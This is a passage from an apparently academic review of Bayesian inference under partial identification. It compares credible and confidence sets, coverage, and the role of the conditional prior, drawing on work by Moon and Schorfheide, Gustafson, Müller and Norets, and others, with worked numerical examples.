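San Martín and González want a Bayesian definition of identification, but theirs stays close to the standard one. The prior affects whether a parameter is identified only by giving some values probability zero. In their example, observations are normal with variance 1 and mean |a|, the absolute value of an unknown number a. Here a is identified if the prior rules out negative values, but not if the prior allows both signs, even when it makes negative values very improbable.

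Suppose the prior for a is normal with mean 3 and variance 1, so that a is positive with probability 99.9 per cent. If unlimited data show that |a| = 2, the positive value is about 160,000 times as probable as the negative one. If they show that |a| = 0.1, the probability that a is positive falls to 65 per cent. Both figures come from comparing the prior's density at the positive and negative values, which no data can distinguish, so a posterior that is nearly certain of the sign is not evidence that the data identify it.

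San Martín and González also recommend dropping the unidentified distinctions from the model. They take a parameter with three possible values, two of which predict the same data, and reduce it to two values. In the plane example, this would leave the rescuers with probabilities only for "region 1" and "elsewhere". This accurately describes what the rescuers can learn by searching region 1, but they have to decide where to look next, so they need to divide the probability of "elsewhere" between regions 2 and 3. Their earlier information may let them do this sensibly, and the definition gives no reason to discard that information.

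Florens and Simoni make the bolder claim that a prior can identify an unidentified parameter without concentrating on particular values of it. In an infinite series of schools, for example, each school has its own true average score, and the distribution of pupils' scores depends only on these averages. The prior treats the school averages as independent draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean γ, and the prior for γ can be as wide as one likes. By the law of large numbers, the mean of all the school averages equals γ with probability one. Since the data identify the school averages, they also identify γ.

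The argument is correct, but it depends on the assumption about how schools vary, which gives probability zero to any series of school averages whose mean is not γ. As Florens and Simoni note, a non-Bayesian would count that assumption as part of the model that generates the data, and γ would then be identified in the ordinary sense. Gelman made a related point in the 2014 discussion, saying that Bayesian models have no strict division between prior and likelihood, most obviously when they have several levels, like this one. So the disagreement about γ is largely about which assumptions to call the prior. The argument for γ does not apply to the sum example, which has only two unknowns, so the law of large numbers cannot be used. Florens and Simoni agree that in models with finitely many parameters a prior can identify something only artificially, for instance by declaring θ in the interval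 example certain to be the midpoint between φ and φ + λ.

Their other claim does apply to the sum example. They show that averaging the identified parameter out of the likelihood can make the data informative about an unidentified one. Suppose Anna averages over the sum given x, which amounts to averaging over her prior for y. In the resulting model, each observation has mean x and variance 5, and any two have covariance 4. Different values of x now give the data different distributions, so x satisfies the standard definition of identification.

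Yet Anna's posterior for x is exactly what it was before, and its precision still never passes 1.25. Identification normally means that unlimited independent observations would reveal the parameter. Here the observations are not independent given x, because they all contain the same y, and averaging any number of them does not remove it. Florens and Simoni make the same point about an example of this form, where the parameter is identified but not "exactly estimable", meaning that even unlimited data would not determine it.

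How much the observations reveal about x depends on where the prior for y came from. If y is the fixed error of a measuring instrument, and the manufacturer's records show that such errors have mean 0 and variance 4, then each reading is evidence about x, because the records indicate how far off the instrument is likely to be. An analyst who chose a variance of 4 for convenience would get the same averaged likelihood and the same posterior for x, but would have no evidence for that variance.

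## Credible sets, confidence sets and the identified set

Researchers usually summarise a posterior by reporting an interval or region with a stated level, such as 90 per cent. A 90 per cent credible set holds 90 per cent of the posterior probability. A 90 per cent confidence set comes from a procedure that covers the true value in at least 90 per cent of repeated samples, whatever that value is. These requirements differ, but in regular, point-identified models with plenty of data the same set meets both.

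With 500 observations from a normal distribution with unknown mean φ and variance 1, and a smooth prior, the posterior for φ is very nearly normal around the sample average with standard deviation 1/√500, or 0.045. The average plus or minus 0.074 is therefore a 90 per cent credible interval. Over repeated samples, the average is normally distributed around φ with the same standard deviation, so it falls within 0.074 of φ in 90 per cent of samples. The same interval is therefore also a 90 per cent confidence interval. Moon and Schorfheide sketch why credible and confidence sets approximately coincide in regular models generally. Both consist approximately of the parameter values whose log likelihood is within a fixed distance of its peak, and a smooth one-to-one change of parameter doesn't affect this.

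### What the posterior approaches

Under partial identification the two kinds of set come apart, and Moon and Schorfheide derive the difference from a theorem about the posterior of θ. Let T be any set of values of θ, such as all values below 0.3. The conditional prior gives T a probability that depends on φ, which we can write as H(φ). Let φ̂ be the maximum likelihood estimate, the value of φ that makes the data most probable. Then, once n is large enough,

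|P(θ in T | data) − H(φ̂)| ≤ M/√n

where M does not depend on n. In a large sample, the posterior probability of T is therefore close to the probability that the conditional prior gave it, evaluated at the estimated φ. This is the finite-sample counterpart of the limiting posterior.

Several of the assumptions ensure that φ can be learned from the data at the usual rate. The estimate φ̂ must converge to the true φ. At any value a fixed distance from the true φ, the log likelihood must be lower than at the true φ by an amount that grows in proportion to n. The log likelihood must also be smooth, with a curvature per observation that converges to a constant. The true φ must lie inside its range of possible values, not on the edge. This condition would fail in the survey with refusers if the share of refusers were unknown and actually zero. Moon and Schorfheide handle such cases separately,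 by cutting off the normal approximation at the edge of the range.

The prior for φ needs a bounded density that is smooth and positive near the true value of φ. David was certain that the sum of x and y was positive, so his prior would not meet this condition if the sum were −2.

The remaining assumption is a Lipschitz condition on H, which means that H can change by at most some constant times the change in φ. The last step of the proof uses it. After n observations, the posterior of φ is spread over a distance of order 1/√n around φ̂, and the Lipschitz condition ensures that the average of H over this posterior differs from H(φ̂) by at most the same order. In the interval example with a uniform conditional prior, H satisfies the condition with constant 1/λ. If λ = 1, raising φ from 0 to 0.01 lowers the probability that θ is below 0.3 from 0.30 to 0.29. If λ = 0, θ equals φ, and H drops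 from 1 to 0 as φ passes 0.3, so no constant satisfies the condition. The model is then point-identified, and the posterior of θ is the ordinary normal curve around φ̂. For a small positive λ the theorem applies, but the approximation is accurate only with a great deal of data.

The published version of the theorem covers all sets T at once. Moon and Schorfheide (2012) prove in *Supplement to Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* that the total absolute difference between the posterior density of θ and the conditional prior density at φ̂ goes to zero in probability. Covering all sets at once matters for credible sets because their boundaries depend on the data. The usual choice is the highest-posterior-density set, which collects the values with the highest density until it holds the stated probability, making it the smallest set that does.

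Liao and Jiang (2010), in *Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models*, report compatible behaviour for models in which the data restrict θ only through inequalities. The posterior vanishes exponentially fast at any fixed distance outside the identified set. If the identified set has an interior, as an interval on a line does, the posterior density inside the set stays above a positive constant.

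### The interval example with 500 observations

In the interval example, θ lies between φ and φ + λ. Let λ = 1, let the noise be normal with variance 1, and suppose that the observations average exactly 0, so that the estimated identified set is the interval from 0 to 1. The prior for φ is flat and the conditional prior of θ is uniform. The posterior density of θ is then

F(√n · θ) − F(√n · (θ − 1))

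where F is the standard normal distribution function. With 500 observations this curve is almost a rectangle. It is close to 1 over most of the interval, passes through one half at 0 and at 1, and is negligible a short distance outside. The theorem suggests that we treat it as exactly rectangular and cut off 5 per cent at each end, which gives a 90 per cent credible interval from 0.05 to 0.95. The exact answer is 0.047 to 0.953.

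The confidence interval extends the estimated identified set by c/√n on both sides, where c solves F(√n + c) − F(−c) = 0.9. With 500 observations, c is 1.28 and the interval runs from −0.057 to 1.057.

| Observations, averaging 0 | 90% credible interval | 90% confidence interval | Coverage of the credible interval when θ = φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.375 to 1.375 | −0.574 to 1.574 | 80% |
| 50 | −0.013 to 1.013 | −0.181 to 1.181 | 54% |
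| 500 | 0.047 to 0.953 | −0.057 to 1.057 | 15% |
| 5,000 | 0.050 to 0.950 | −0.018 to 1.018 | 0.02% |
| unlimited | 0.05 to 0.95 | 0 to 1 | 0% |

With five observations, uncertainty about φ dominates and both intervals extend well beyond the estimated identified set. With 64 or more observations, the credible interval fits inside the set. The confidence interval always extends beyond it, but by less as the sample grows.

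The last column is for the case where θ is at the bottom of its identified set, which in the survey would mean that none of the refusers would have said yes. The credible interval then covers θ less often as the sample grows. With five observations the interval is usually wide enough to include θ, but with 5,000 it almost always starts about 0.05 above θ.

### Why the confidence interval reaches outside

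A 90 per cent confidence interval has to cover θ in 90 per cent of samples even when θ = φ. In that case the estimated identified set covers θ only half the time, because its lower end, φ̂, is above φ in half of all samples. To raise the coverage to 90 per cent, the researcher has to lower that end by 1.28 standard errors, since a normal estimate overshoots by more than that in only 10 per cent of samples. The researcher also has to raise the upper end by the same amount, in case θ = φ + 1.

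Moon and Schorfheide generalise this. They consider a value of θ for which the true φ is on the boundary of the values compatible with that θ. If φ̂ falls among the compatible values in fewer than 90 per cent of samples, a 90 per cent confidence set must extend beyond the estimated identified set. In the interval example this probability is one half, so every confidence interval of this form with a level above 50 per cent must extend beyond the estimated identified set.

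The difference remains when the frequentist also averages the likelihood over a prior. Moon and Schorfheide show this by giving the frequentist the same averaged likelihood as the Bayesian, with uniform weights over the identified set. Its graph is the posterior density above. The frequentist keeps every θ at which the density exceeds 0.1 and gets almost exactly the same confidence interval as before, from −0.057 to 1.057, which holds 99.6 per cent of the posterior probability. The Bayesian keeps only the values at which the density exceeds 0.85, because those already hold 90 per cent. The frequentist's cutoff is lower because the confidence interval must cover θ wherever it may be.

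The supplement compares the two sets in other models that meet the conditions of the theorem. As the sample grows, the posterior probability of the part of a 90 per cent highest-posterior-density credible set outside the 90 per cent confidence set approaches zero, while the part of the confidence set outside the credible set keeps a posterior probability of at least 10 per cent.

The multiplier 1.28 is valid only when the identified set is long compared with the standard error. If λ = 0, an error in either direction can make the interval miss θ, and the right multiplier is the usual 1.645. An interval that used 1.28 would then cover θ only 80 per cent of the time. For any fixed positive λ, its coverage would rise towards 90 per cent as n grew, but at every sample size coverage would still be near 80 per cent for small enough λ. Frequentists therefore want coverage to hold uniformly, over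 all parameter values at the same sample size, and Moon and Schorfheide call establishing this the main challenge for frequentist work on these models. The equation for c above meets this requirement because c moves from 1.645 to 1.28 as √n times λ increases.

### Covering the true value or covering the whole set

So far the confidence interval has had to cover the true θ. If it must instead cover the whole identified set, it tends to be larger, as Imbens and Manski pointed out. In the interval example, it must then contain both φ and φ + 1. It can miss φ if φ̂ is too high and φ + 1 if φ̂ is too low, so the multiplier has to allow for errors in both directions. The multiplier is 1.645 for every λ, and with 500 observations the interval runs from −0.074 to 1.074 instead of from −0.057 to 1.057.

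The difference is small here, but the two intervals suit different questions. A health authority needs an interval for the true value if it wants to know where the prevalence of a disease lies, and an interval for the identified set if it wants to know whether the test results exclude every prevalence above 30 per cent. Moon and Schorfheide found the literature unclear about when an empirical researcher should prefer one to the other. Their best argument for covering the whole set, which they called loose, is that some readers may want to guard against the worst value in it. A Bayesian who minimises expected loss needs only the posterior of θ, but can also construct a credible set for the identified set.

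Estimating the identified set is a separate task from covering it. Molinari describes the usual measure of an estimate's accuracy, the Hausdorff distance between the estimated and true sets, which is the greatest distance from any point in either set to the nearest point in the other. In the interval example, this distance is the size of the error in φ̂, so it goes to zero as the sample grows. But the estimated set still covers a θ at the bottom end of the identified set only half the time, at every sample size, so it is not a confidence set.

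### The whole parameter vector

The comparison changes if the analyst wants a region for all the structural parameters together. In the interval example, these are θ and α, where α is again θ − φ. The pair (θ, α) determines φ, and for a given φ the identified set is a line segment in the plane. Different values of φ give parallel segments that never touch.

The Lipschitz condition then fails for some of the relevant sets. A thin strip around one segment has probability 1 under the conditional prior at that segment's φ and probability 0 at a slightly different φ. The estimated segment has no area, so it has posterior probability zero while any uncertainty about φ remains, and it cannot be a credible set. A credible region has to extend to both sides of it.

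Moon and Schorfheide look for the smallest such region. With a uniform conditional prior, the posterior density is constant along the segment and falls off on either side of it. A region that left out the ends of the segment would have to be wider to contain the same probability. Leaving out 5 per cent of the length, for instance, would increase the area by about 12 per cent. The smallest 90 per cent credible region is therefore a strip along the whole segment, with θ − α within 1.645 standard errors of φ̂. This is also the 90 per cent confidence region.

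The agreement depends on the uniform conditional prior, since with an uneven one the smallest region would be narrower where the density is low. It also disappears when the analyst asks about θ alone, for which the credible interval is still about 0.05 to 0.95. Macroeconomists meet the same structure in structural vector autoregressions, models that trace how shocks spread through an economy. The full set of structural parameters in these models determines the distribution of the data but cannot be uniquely recovered from it.

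### Two firms deciding whether to enter a market

Moon and Schorfheide also test the theory on a case where nobody would work out the conditional prior by hand. Two firms decide, market by market, whether to enter. Each earns more as a monopolist than when both enter, and its profits also vary randomly between markets in ways that the firms can see but the economist can't. The economist assumes that the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither firm would do better by changing only its own decision.

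In some markets, either firm could make money alone but neither could if both entered. Such a market has two equilibria, one with each firm as the monopolist, and the model doesn't determine which occurs. An extra parameter α gives the probability that firm 1 is the one that enters.

The true parameter values in the simulation make 14 per cent of markets contested. Neither firm enters in 7 per cent of markets and both enter in 12 per cent. Firm 1 is the monopolist in 38 to 52 per cent, depending on α. At the true α of 0.7, firm 1 is the monopolist in 48 per cent and firm 2 in the remaining 33 per cent. The identified parameter φ consists of the frequencies of these four outcomes. Only three are free, since they must add up to 100 per cent, but the model has five unknowns: two profit parameters for each firm, and α. The profit parameters therefore remain partially identified.

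The analyst gives the profit parameters wide normal priors, restricted so that competition can't raise profits, and tries three priors for α, with means of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Each prior for α leads to a different conditional prior for the profit parameters. An analyst who thinks firm 2 usually takes the contested markets has to attribute more of firm 1's monopolies to markets where no other outcome was possible, which implies different profits.

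With 50 markets, the posterior for φ is nearly the same under all three priors. The posteriors for the profit parameters differ somewhat, but uncertainty about φ dominates them. This is to be expected, because the observed frequency of firm 1 monopolies has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, half the width of the range that remains because α is unknown. With 1,000 markets, the standard error falls to 1.6 points, but the range is as wide as before. The simulated posterior draws for firm 1's parameters then cluster near the estimated identified set, and the differences between the conditional priors would remain if the sample grew further.

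The supplement to the published version describes two priors on the profit parameters and the selection probability, and a third that is flat over the outcome frequencies and uniform over the identified set for firm 1's two parameters. Analysts must construct the third prior deliberately. When they start from profits instead, nonlinear equations determine the conditional prior, and Moon and Schorfheide warn that these can unintentionally make it highly informative. In the published abstract, they recommend that researchers report the estimated identified set and information about the conditional prior alongside any credible set. This seems necessary in this game, because a reader could not guess from wide normal priors on profits how they distribute probability within the identified set.

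### Coverage at one true value and on average

The last column of the earlier table illustrates a general fact. Gustafson observes that, as the sample grows, a credible interval in a partially identified model converges to a fixed interval of positive length. That interval either contains the true value or doesn't. For any one true value, apart from borderline cases, the limiting coverage of a 90 per cent credible interval is therefore either 100 per cent or 0.

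Averaged over the prior, though, a 90 per cent credible interval has exactly 90 per cent coverage at any sample size, whether or not the model is identified. If we repeatedly draw a true value from the prior and then draw data given that value, the interval has a 90 per cent posterior probability of containing the true value, whatever the data turn out to be. Averaging over all possible data sets therefore also gives 90 per cent. This result requires true values to arise with the frequencies in the analyst's prior.

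Gustafson then proves the stronger result that, among the true parameters that share any given value of an identified quantity, the limiting interval still fails for exactly 10 per cent, as measured by the prior. Unlimited data reveal the identified quantity anyway, so an analyst who had known it from the start would end up with the same limiting interval, and averaging over that better-informed prior must again give 90 per cent coverage. So an analyst whose prior for φ was badly wrong is no more likely to miss θ in the limit than one whose prior for φ was good, if both have the right conditional prior.

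In the survey, once sampling error is gone, the share of the population that would say yes is 48 per cent plus one-fifth of the unknown share of refusers who would say yes. An analyst with a uniform prior for that unknown share reports a 90 per cent credible interval from 49 to 67 per cent. This interval misses the true figure if fewer than 5 per cent or more than 95 per cent of refusers would say yes. The analyst who expected refusers mostly to mean no reports an interval from 48 to 52.5 per cent, which misses the true figure if more than 23 per cent of refusers would say yes. If refusers are just like respondents, the true figure is 60 per cent, so in every large survey the first analyst's interval contains it and the second analyst's does not.

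### Where coverage fails in the trial with non-compliance

It is harder to say which true values cause failure when there is more than one unidentified parameter. Gustafson examines this in his randomised trial with never-takers, always-takers and compliers, where each subject either responds or doesn't. The two unidentified parameters are u, the average response of never-takers with treatment, and v, the average response of always-takers without it. Both have uniform priors, and the target is again the average effect of treatment in the whole population.

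With 20 per cent never-takers and 10 per cent always-takers, as before, the limiting posterior is the trapezoid 30 percentage points wide, and the 95 per cent credible interval takes in the middle 23.7 points. It misses the true effect when

|0.2(u − ½) − 0.1(v − ½)| > 0.118

An extreme value of u alone does not make the interval fail. Even if every never-taker would respond to treatment, so that u = 1, the interval fails only if v is below about 0.32. If both are extreme in the same direction, say u = v = 0.95, the two errors partly cancel and the interval covers the truth, but if u = 0.95 and v = 0.05, the errors add up and it does not. In the unit square of u and v, the failures fill two small triangles in opposite corners, each with area 0.025. Together they make up the 5 per cent of the prior that the theorem requires.

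The shape of the triangles depends on the proportions of never-takers and always-takers, which the trial identifies. With u = 0.98 and v = 0.25, the interval misses the truth in the population above, but it would not if the proportions were reversed, with 10 per cent never-takers and 20 per cent always-takers. If there were no always-takers, v would not matter and the interval would fail when u was below 0.025 or above 0.975. So the values of the unidentified parameters that cause failure differ from one population to another. Gustafson also drew parameter values from the prior and checked which ones caused failure. Many of the values that did had an average treatment effect near the middle of its prior, so the interval can miss the target even when the target's value is unsurprising.

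Another of Gustafson's examples shows how slowly the coverage reaches 0 or 100 per cent. A fallible test gives 25 per cent positive results, and the researcher knows that its sensitivity is at least 0.7 and its specificity at least 0.9, so the prevalence must be between 16.7 and 35.7 per cent. Gustafson computed the coverage of a 90 per cent credible interval at five true prevalences, from 28.6 to 34.3 per cent, using 4,000 simulated data sets for each sample size. As the samples grew, coverage rose towards 100 per cent at the three lower prevalences and fell towards zero at the two highest, 32.9 and 34.3 per cent. Gustafson describes the fall towards zero as slow in practical terms, so someone who checked the method only on moderate samples could easily conclude that it performs tolerably near the upper limit.

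### Two guarantees and their critics

A frequentist will object that coverage averaged over the prior is of little use to someone studying a single population. The share of yes answers among the refusers in this survey is a fixed number, not a draw from the analyst's prior. If that share is 2 per cent, the interval from the uniform prior will miss the true value in practically every large survey of that population. This objection would not arise in a regular model, because the credible interval has approximately the right coverage at every true value, and the analyst need not defend the prior to get it.

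Bayesians reply that coverage describes a procedure before anybody has seen the data, and can badly misdescribe what a particular data set shows. Müller and Norets (2016), in *Credibility of Confidence Sets in Nonstandard Econometric Problems*, give an example with one observation from a normal distribution whose mean is known to be positive and whose variance is 1. The usual 95 per cent interval, cut off at zero, is a valid confidence interval. But if the observation is −1.9, the interval runs from 0 to 0.06, and if it is −2.5, the interval is empty. An interval as short as the first would suggest very precise knowledge of the mean, although it is short only because of an unlucky draw.

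Müller and Norets make the complaint precise with a bet. An inspector who doesn't know the true value sees the data and the interval, and may object to the interval. When she objects to a 90 per cent interval, she wins 1 if the true value is outside it and loses one ninth if it is inside. The interval is bet-proof if no strategy for objecting gives her a profit on average whatever the true value is, and unreasonable otherwise. Earlier statisticians had shown that a set is bet-proof if and only if it contains a credible set of the same level for some prior. By this standard, Müller and Norets find popular confidence intervals for a version of Imbens and Manski's problem "quite unreasonable".

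This counts against particular confidence intervals, but it gives only limited support to credible intervals, because every credible interval from a proper prior is bet-proof, including the one from the analyst who expected refusers to mean no. An inspector who always objected to that interval would do very well if refusers resembled respondents and would lose if the analyst was right. Bet-proofness requires only that she can't win in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish a good conditional prior from a bad one.

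Müller and Norets also give a defence of coverage that should appeal to Bayesians, which they take from the statistician G. K. Robinson. If a procedure covers the true value at least 90 per cent of the time at every parameter value, its average coverage is at least 90 per cent under every prior, so people with very different beliefs can all accept it before the data arrive. The survey analysts could not accept each other's intervals. The analyst who expected refusers to mean no gives the uniform analyst's interval, from 49 to 67 per cent, only a 63 per cent chance of containing the truth. The uniform analyst gives the other's interval, from 48 to 52.5 per cent, a 23 per cent chance. Both would accept the interval from 48 to 68 per cent.

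Müller and Norets try to satisfy both sides by finding the set with the shortest weighted average length that has the required coverage and always contains a chosen credible set. This removes empty and unreasonably short intervals. It can't make the interval narrower than coverage allows, so under partial identification the interval still extends beyond the estimated identified set. An analyst who reports a narrower interval must rely on the conditional prior, and more surveys of the same kind will never show whether the 90 per cent probability attached to that interval is justified. Follow-up studies that reached the refusers in many similar surveys could show this, because they would reveal how often the share of yes answers among refusers is below 5 per cent or above 95.

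## Whether the shape of the posterior inside the identified set is information

An analyst who reports a credible interval narrower than the identified set is relying on the posterior's shape inside that set. Non-Bayesian methods have no counterpart to this shape. Because data never revise the conditional prior, the posterior's ranking of the values in the set might only repeat what the analyst already believed. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) comes close to this view, saying that the data only locate the set and the prior determines the rest. *Bayesian Inference for Sequential Treatments under Latent Sequential Ignorability* (2016) says instead that the shape may provide valuable information, though how much may depend on the prior.

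Gustafson (2010), in *Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Models*, examined how useful the shape is in several models. His 2011 technical report introduced a way to measure its value, and the journal version appeared in 2014. The figures below come from the 2011 report.

### Scoring a density by its height at the truth

Gustafson scores a density by the logarithm of its height at the true value. In the survey with refusers, the analyst with the uniform prior ends up with a flat density from 48 to 68 per cent. The analyst who expected most refusers to mean no ends up with a density that is higher than the flat one at the true value if fewer than 24 per cent of refusers would say yes, and lower otherwise. It is 3.9 times as high if 10 per cent would say yes, but only 0.6 per cent as high if 60 per cent would, the same share as among respondents.

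We can't tell from one population which density is better, so Gustafson averages the score over many imaginary populations, drawing their true parameter values from the analyst's own prior. On this average, no other density based on the same data scores higher than the posterior. Let p be the posterior density and q any other such density. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of log(q/p) is at most the logarithm of the average of q/p. If the truth is distributed according to p, the average of q/p is at most 1, so q's average advantage over p is at most log 1, which is zero.

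The posterior is therefore bound to do better, and the exercise can only measure by how much. The exercise also assumes that true values follow the analyst's prior, which matters a great deal in the survey. If the share of yes answers among refusers varies between populations as the second analyst expects, that analyst's density at the true value is typically 3.7 times the flat density, where "typically" refers to the exponential of the average log ratio. If all shares are equally common, it is typically 0.3 per cent of the flat density.

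### Two sources of gain

With unlimited data, the limiting posterior uses everything in φ. Gustafson compares it with three densities that use only the end points of the identified set. One is uniform over the set. Another is the truncated prior, which is the analyst's original prior for the target, cut off at the end points and rescaled. The third is the best density that anyone with this prior could construct from the end points alone. It averages the limiting posteriors of all the values of φ that share the set, weighted by their prior probability. We can call it the set-only density. The advantage of the limiting posterior over the uniform density then splits in two:

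log(limiting posterior / uniform) = log(set-only / uniform) + log(limiting posterior / set-only)

The first term is the gain from combining the set with the full prior, and the second is the gain from whatever else can be learned from the data. Neither can be negative on average. The second is zero whenever each identified set belongs to only one φ, as in the survey, where the end points 48 and 68 determine both the share who said yes and the share who refused.

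The same split works with the truncated prior in place of the uniform density, with the advantage that the gain is then the same on every scale. The gain over the uniform density depends on the scale the analyst chooses, because a density that is uniform for a prevalence is not uniform for its logarithm.

### The trial and a study of genes and environment

Gustafson applies the test to two models. One is the randomised trial with never-takers, always-takers and compliers, where the target is the average treatment effect and all priors are uniform.

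In the other example, researchers ask how much an environmental exposure raises the risk of a disease among carriers of a genotype, measured as the difference in risk between exposed and unexposed carriers. They have records of disease and genotype but not of exposure, although they know what share of the population is exposed. They assume that exposure is unrelated to genotype, and that unexposed people run the same risk whatever their genotype. The unknowns are the risks for unexposed people, exposed carriers and exposed non-carriers. The data determine only the overall disease rates among carriers and among non-carriers, which gives two equations for three unknowns. Each risk p has an independent prior with density proportional to p(1 − p), which mildly disfavours values near 0 and 1.

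For each model, Gustafson drew 10,000 sets of true values from the prior. The table gives the average gain in log height, followed by the corresponding percentage gain in typical height.

| Comparison | Compliance trial | Gene–environment study |
|---|---|---|
| Set-only density over uniform density | 0.088 (9%) | 0.189 (21%) |
| Set-only density over truncated prior | 0.141 (15%) | 0.154 (17%) |
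| Limiting posterior over set-only density | 0.0235 (2.4%) | 0.0029 (0.3%) |

Almost all the gain comes from the first source. The second is larger than simulation error in both models (the standard errors are 0.0023 and 0.0007), but Gustafson considers it negligible in practice for the gene–environment study. Together, the two sources typically make the limiting posterior 12 to 21 per cent higher at the truth than the uniform density or the truncated prior. Gustafson puts the gain at 10 to 15 per cent, which is a little lower than his figures imply.

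These amounts are modest. Shortening an interval by about 11 per cent also makes a uniform density over it 12 per cent higher, so in the trial, knowing the shape is about as informative as narrowing a 30-point interval to 27 points.

The truncated prior does badly because it ranks values by what the analyst believed before learning the identified parameter. The analyst's prior for the treatment effect peaks at zero. Suppose the data then confine the effect to between 30 and 70 percentage points. The truncated prior makes 30 the most probable value because it is closest to zero, while the limiting posterior centres on 50. The peak at zero came from averaging over all the values the identified parameter might have had, so it is irrelevant once that parameter is known. The limiting posterior can therefore rank values inside the set very differently from the analyst's original prior, even though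 the data have not revised the conditional prior.

But the prior can remove the shape. If each risk in the gene–environment study has a uniform prior, the limiting posterior is flat over the identified set for every φ. Under the slightly curved priors, the shape adds 21 per cent to the uniform density.

### One identified set with two limiting posteriors

The second gain is small, but it counts against the view that unlimited data reveal only the identified set. It exists because different values of φ can lead to the same set.

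In the trial, the width of the identified set is the combined share of never-takers and always-takers, and its centre depends on the responses that the trial identifies. Gustafson considers populations with 60 per cent compliers in which the set runs from 30 to 70 points. Never-takers and always-takers might make up 35 and 5 per cent of the population, or 25 and 15 per cent. The trial identifies the split, but the set is the same in both cases.

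The limiting posteriors differ. With the 35–5 split, nearly all the uncertainty comes from u, the never-takers' average response if they had treatment, and the trapezoidal posterior is almost rectangular. With the 25–15 split, v, the always-takers' average response without treatment, matters more. An effect near the end of the range then requires extreme values of both u and v, which is improbable when they are independent. The probability that the effect exceeds 65 points is 7.1 per cent with the first split and 3.3 per cent with the second.

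In the gene–environment study, suppose that half the population is exposed and 30 per cent of carriers have the disease. The difference in risk then lies between −0.6 and 0.6, whether 30 or 50 per cent of non-carriers have the disease. If 30 per cent of non-carriers have it, a high risk among the unexposed would force the risk for both exposed groups towards zero. The prior gives that little weight, so it favours a low risk among the unexposed, and the limiting posterior for the difference has a mean of 0.07. If 50 per cent of non-carriers have it, the mean is −0.07. The two means differ by only 0.14 in a range 1.2 wide, so analysts lose little information if they know only the identified set.

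Gustafson concludes that unlimited data can reveal more than the identified set. They do reveal more about φ, but what that extra knowledge implies about the target still depends on the conditional prior. Another analyst of the trial might think that the strength of the treatment governs both unknown responses. Where treatment works well, never-takers would respond to it, so u is high, and always-takers would do badly without it, so v is low. In the extreme case, v = 1 − u. Each response still has a uniform prior, but the limiting posterior for the effect is now flat over the whole identified set, whatever the split. This analyst puts the probability of an effect above 65 points at 12.5 per cent for both splits, and the second gain is then zero.

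### What the robustness check can test

Gustafson recognises that his comparison favours the posterior because it uses the same prior to generate the true values and to analyse them. He therefore repeats it for the trial with two different priors. The analyst keeps a uniform prior, Dirichlet(1, 1, 1), for the shares of compliers, never-takers and always-takers. The true shares instead come from Dirichlet(1, 1 + λ, 1 + λ), where λ measures the mismatch. He chose to change the three weights in this direction because it initially changes the posterior's advantage over the uniform density fastest.

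At λ = −0.9, nature's prior is Dirichlet(1, 0.1, 0.1). In 40 per cent of the populations it generates, never-takers and always-takers together make up less than 1 per cent. The analyst's prior gives that event a probability of one in ten thousand. Yet over 5,000 draws the limiting posterior scored better than the uniform density, which Gustafson takes to suggest "considerable robustness".

But this result was guaranteed, because the check varies only the part of the prior that data would correct anyway. The trial identifies the shares, and nature and the analyst still give u and v the same independent uniform distributions, so at every φ the analyst's limiting posterior is exactly the distribution from which nature draws the treatment effect. By the argument from the concave logarithm, this posterior can't score worse on average than the uniform density, whatever distribution the shares have.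 Changing the shares can only change the size of the advantage, which is 21 per cent when never-takers and always-takers are equally common and zero when one group is absent.

It does not test the assumed distribution of u and v, which no amount of trial data would correct. Suppose u and v follow the other analyst's prior, with u uniform and v = 1 − u, and the shares follow the original uniform prior. The limiting posterior based on independence is then typically 18 per cent lower at the truth than the uniform density, instead of 12 per cent higher. Perfect dependence is an extreme assumption, but complete independence is also extreme if one treatment acts on both groups.

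The gene–environment study is similarly fragile. If the three risks are in fact drawn from uniform priors, the correct density over the identified set is uniform, and the analyst with curved priors must do worse than someone who reports the set without ranking the points in it.

### Informative priors in moment inequality models

Liao and Jiang take a more favourable view in *Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models*. A moment inequality is an assumption that the average of some known function of the data and θ is not negative. For instance, if a survey records incomes only in brackets, mean income is at least the average of the lower ends and at most the average of the upper ends. These two inequalities restrict θ, which here is mean income, without describing how incomes are distributed.

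Bayes' rule requires a likelihood, so Liao and Jiang construct one. They treat the unknown amount by which each inequality holds, its slack, as an additional parameter. Given θ and the slacks, the sample averages are approximately normal in a large sample, which gives an approximate likelihood. They give each slack an exponential prior and average over it. They show that in large samples the resulting posterior vanishes outside the identified set but not inside it. This result does not determine the posterior's shape inside the set.

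Liao and Jiang regard the posterior's shape inside the identified set as an advantage over non-Bayesian methods. In one simulation, the lower ends average 0 and the upper ends 5, so θ lies between 0 and 5. With a normal prior for θ that has mean 0 and variance 0.25, most of the posterior falls between 0 and 2. They acknowledge that this posterior tends to understate the identified set, but say that it provides more information about the location of θ. The simulation cannot support that claim, because it generates only the two ends, without a true θ. With a prior centred on 5, the same data would have produced a posterior concentrated near the top of the set.

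Even a flat prior for θ does not give a flat posterior in this simulation, because the exponential priors on the slack, with rate 0.5 at the lower end and 0.1 at the upper end, multiply the density by e^(−0.4θ). The density is therefore about seven times as high at 0 as at 5. With 500 observations, Liao and Jiang report an interval from 0.40 to 3.34 after removing 16 per cent of the posterior from each tail, whereas a flat posterior would have given about 0.80 to 4.20.

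Their second simulation is a regression with two coefficients, whose identified set is a long, thin parallelogram with its far corners at (−8, 10) and (11, −7). They suppose an earlier study estimated the coefficients at about 10 and −6, each with a standard deviation of 12, and use this as the prior. The posterior draws gather near (11, −7). The posterior's shape is useful here if such a study exists and concerns the same coefficients, since an analyst who reported only the parallelogram would ignore relevant evidence. An earlier study with estimates of −7 and 9 would have moved the draws near (−8, 10) instead, and the new data could not have shown which study was right.

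Liao and Jiang also argue that the posterior's shape is informative without such a study. If the posterior is uniform over the parallelogram, the first coefficient ranges from −8 to 11, but values between 1 and 2 are the most probable because they are compatible with a wider range of values of the second coefficient. This is evidence about the first coefficient only if the analyst has reason to think that equal areas of the parallelogram are equally probable.

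One practical recommendation is to use a flat prior to estimate the identified set and an informative one to learn about the true value. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) lets researchers use a uniform prior or confine their inference to the identified set if they find a prior on θ hard to specify or contrary to the spirit of partial identification.

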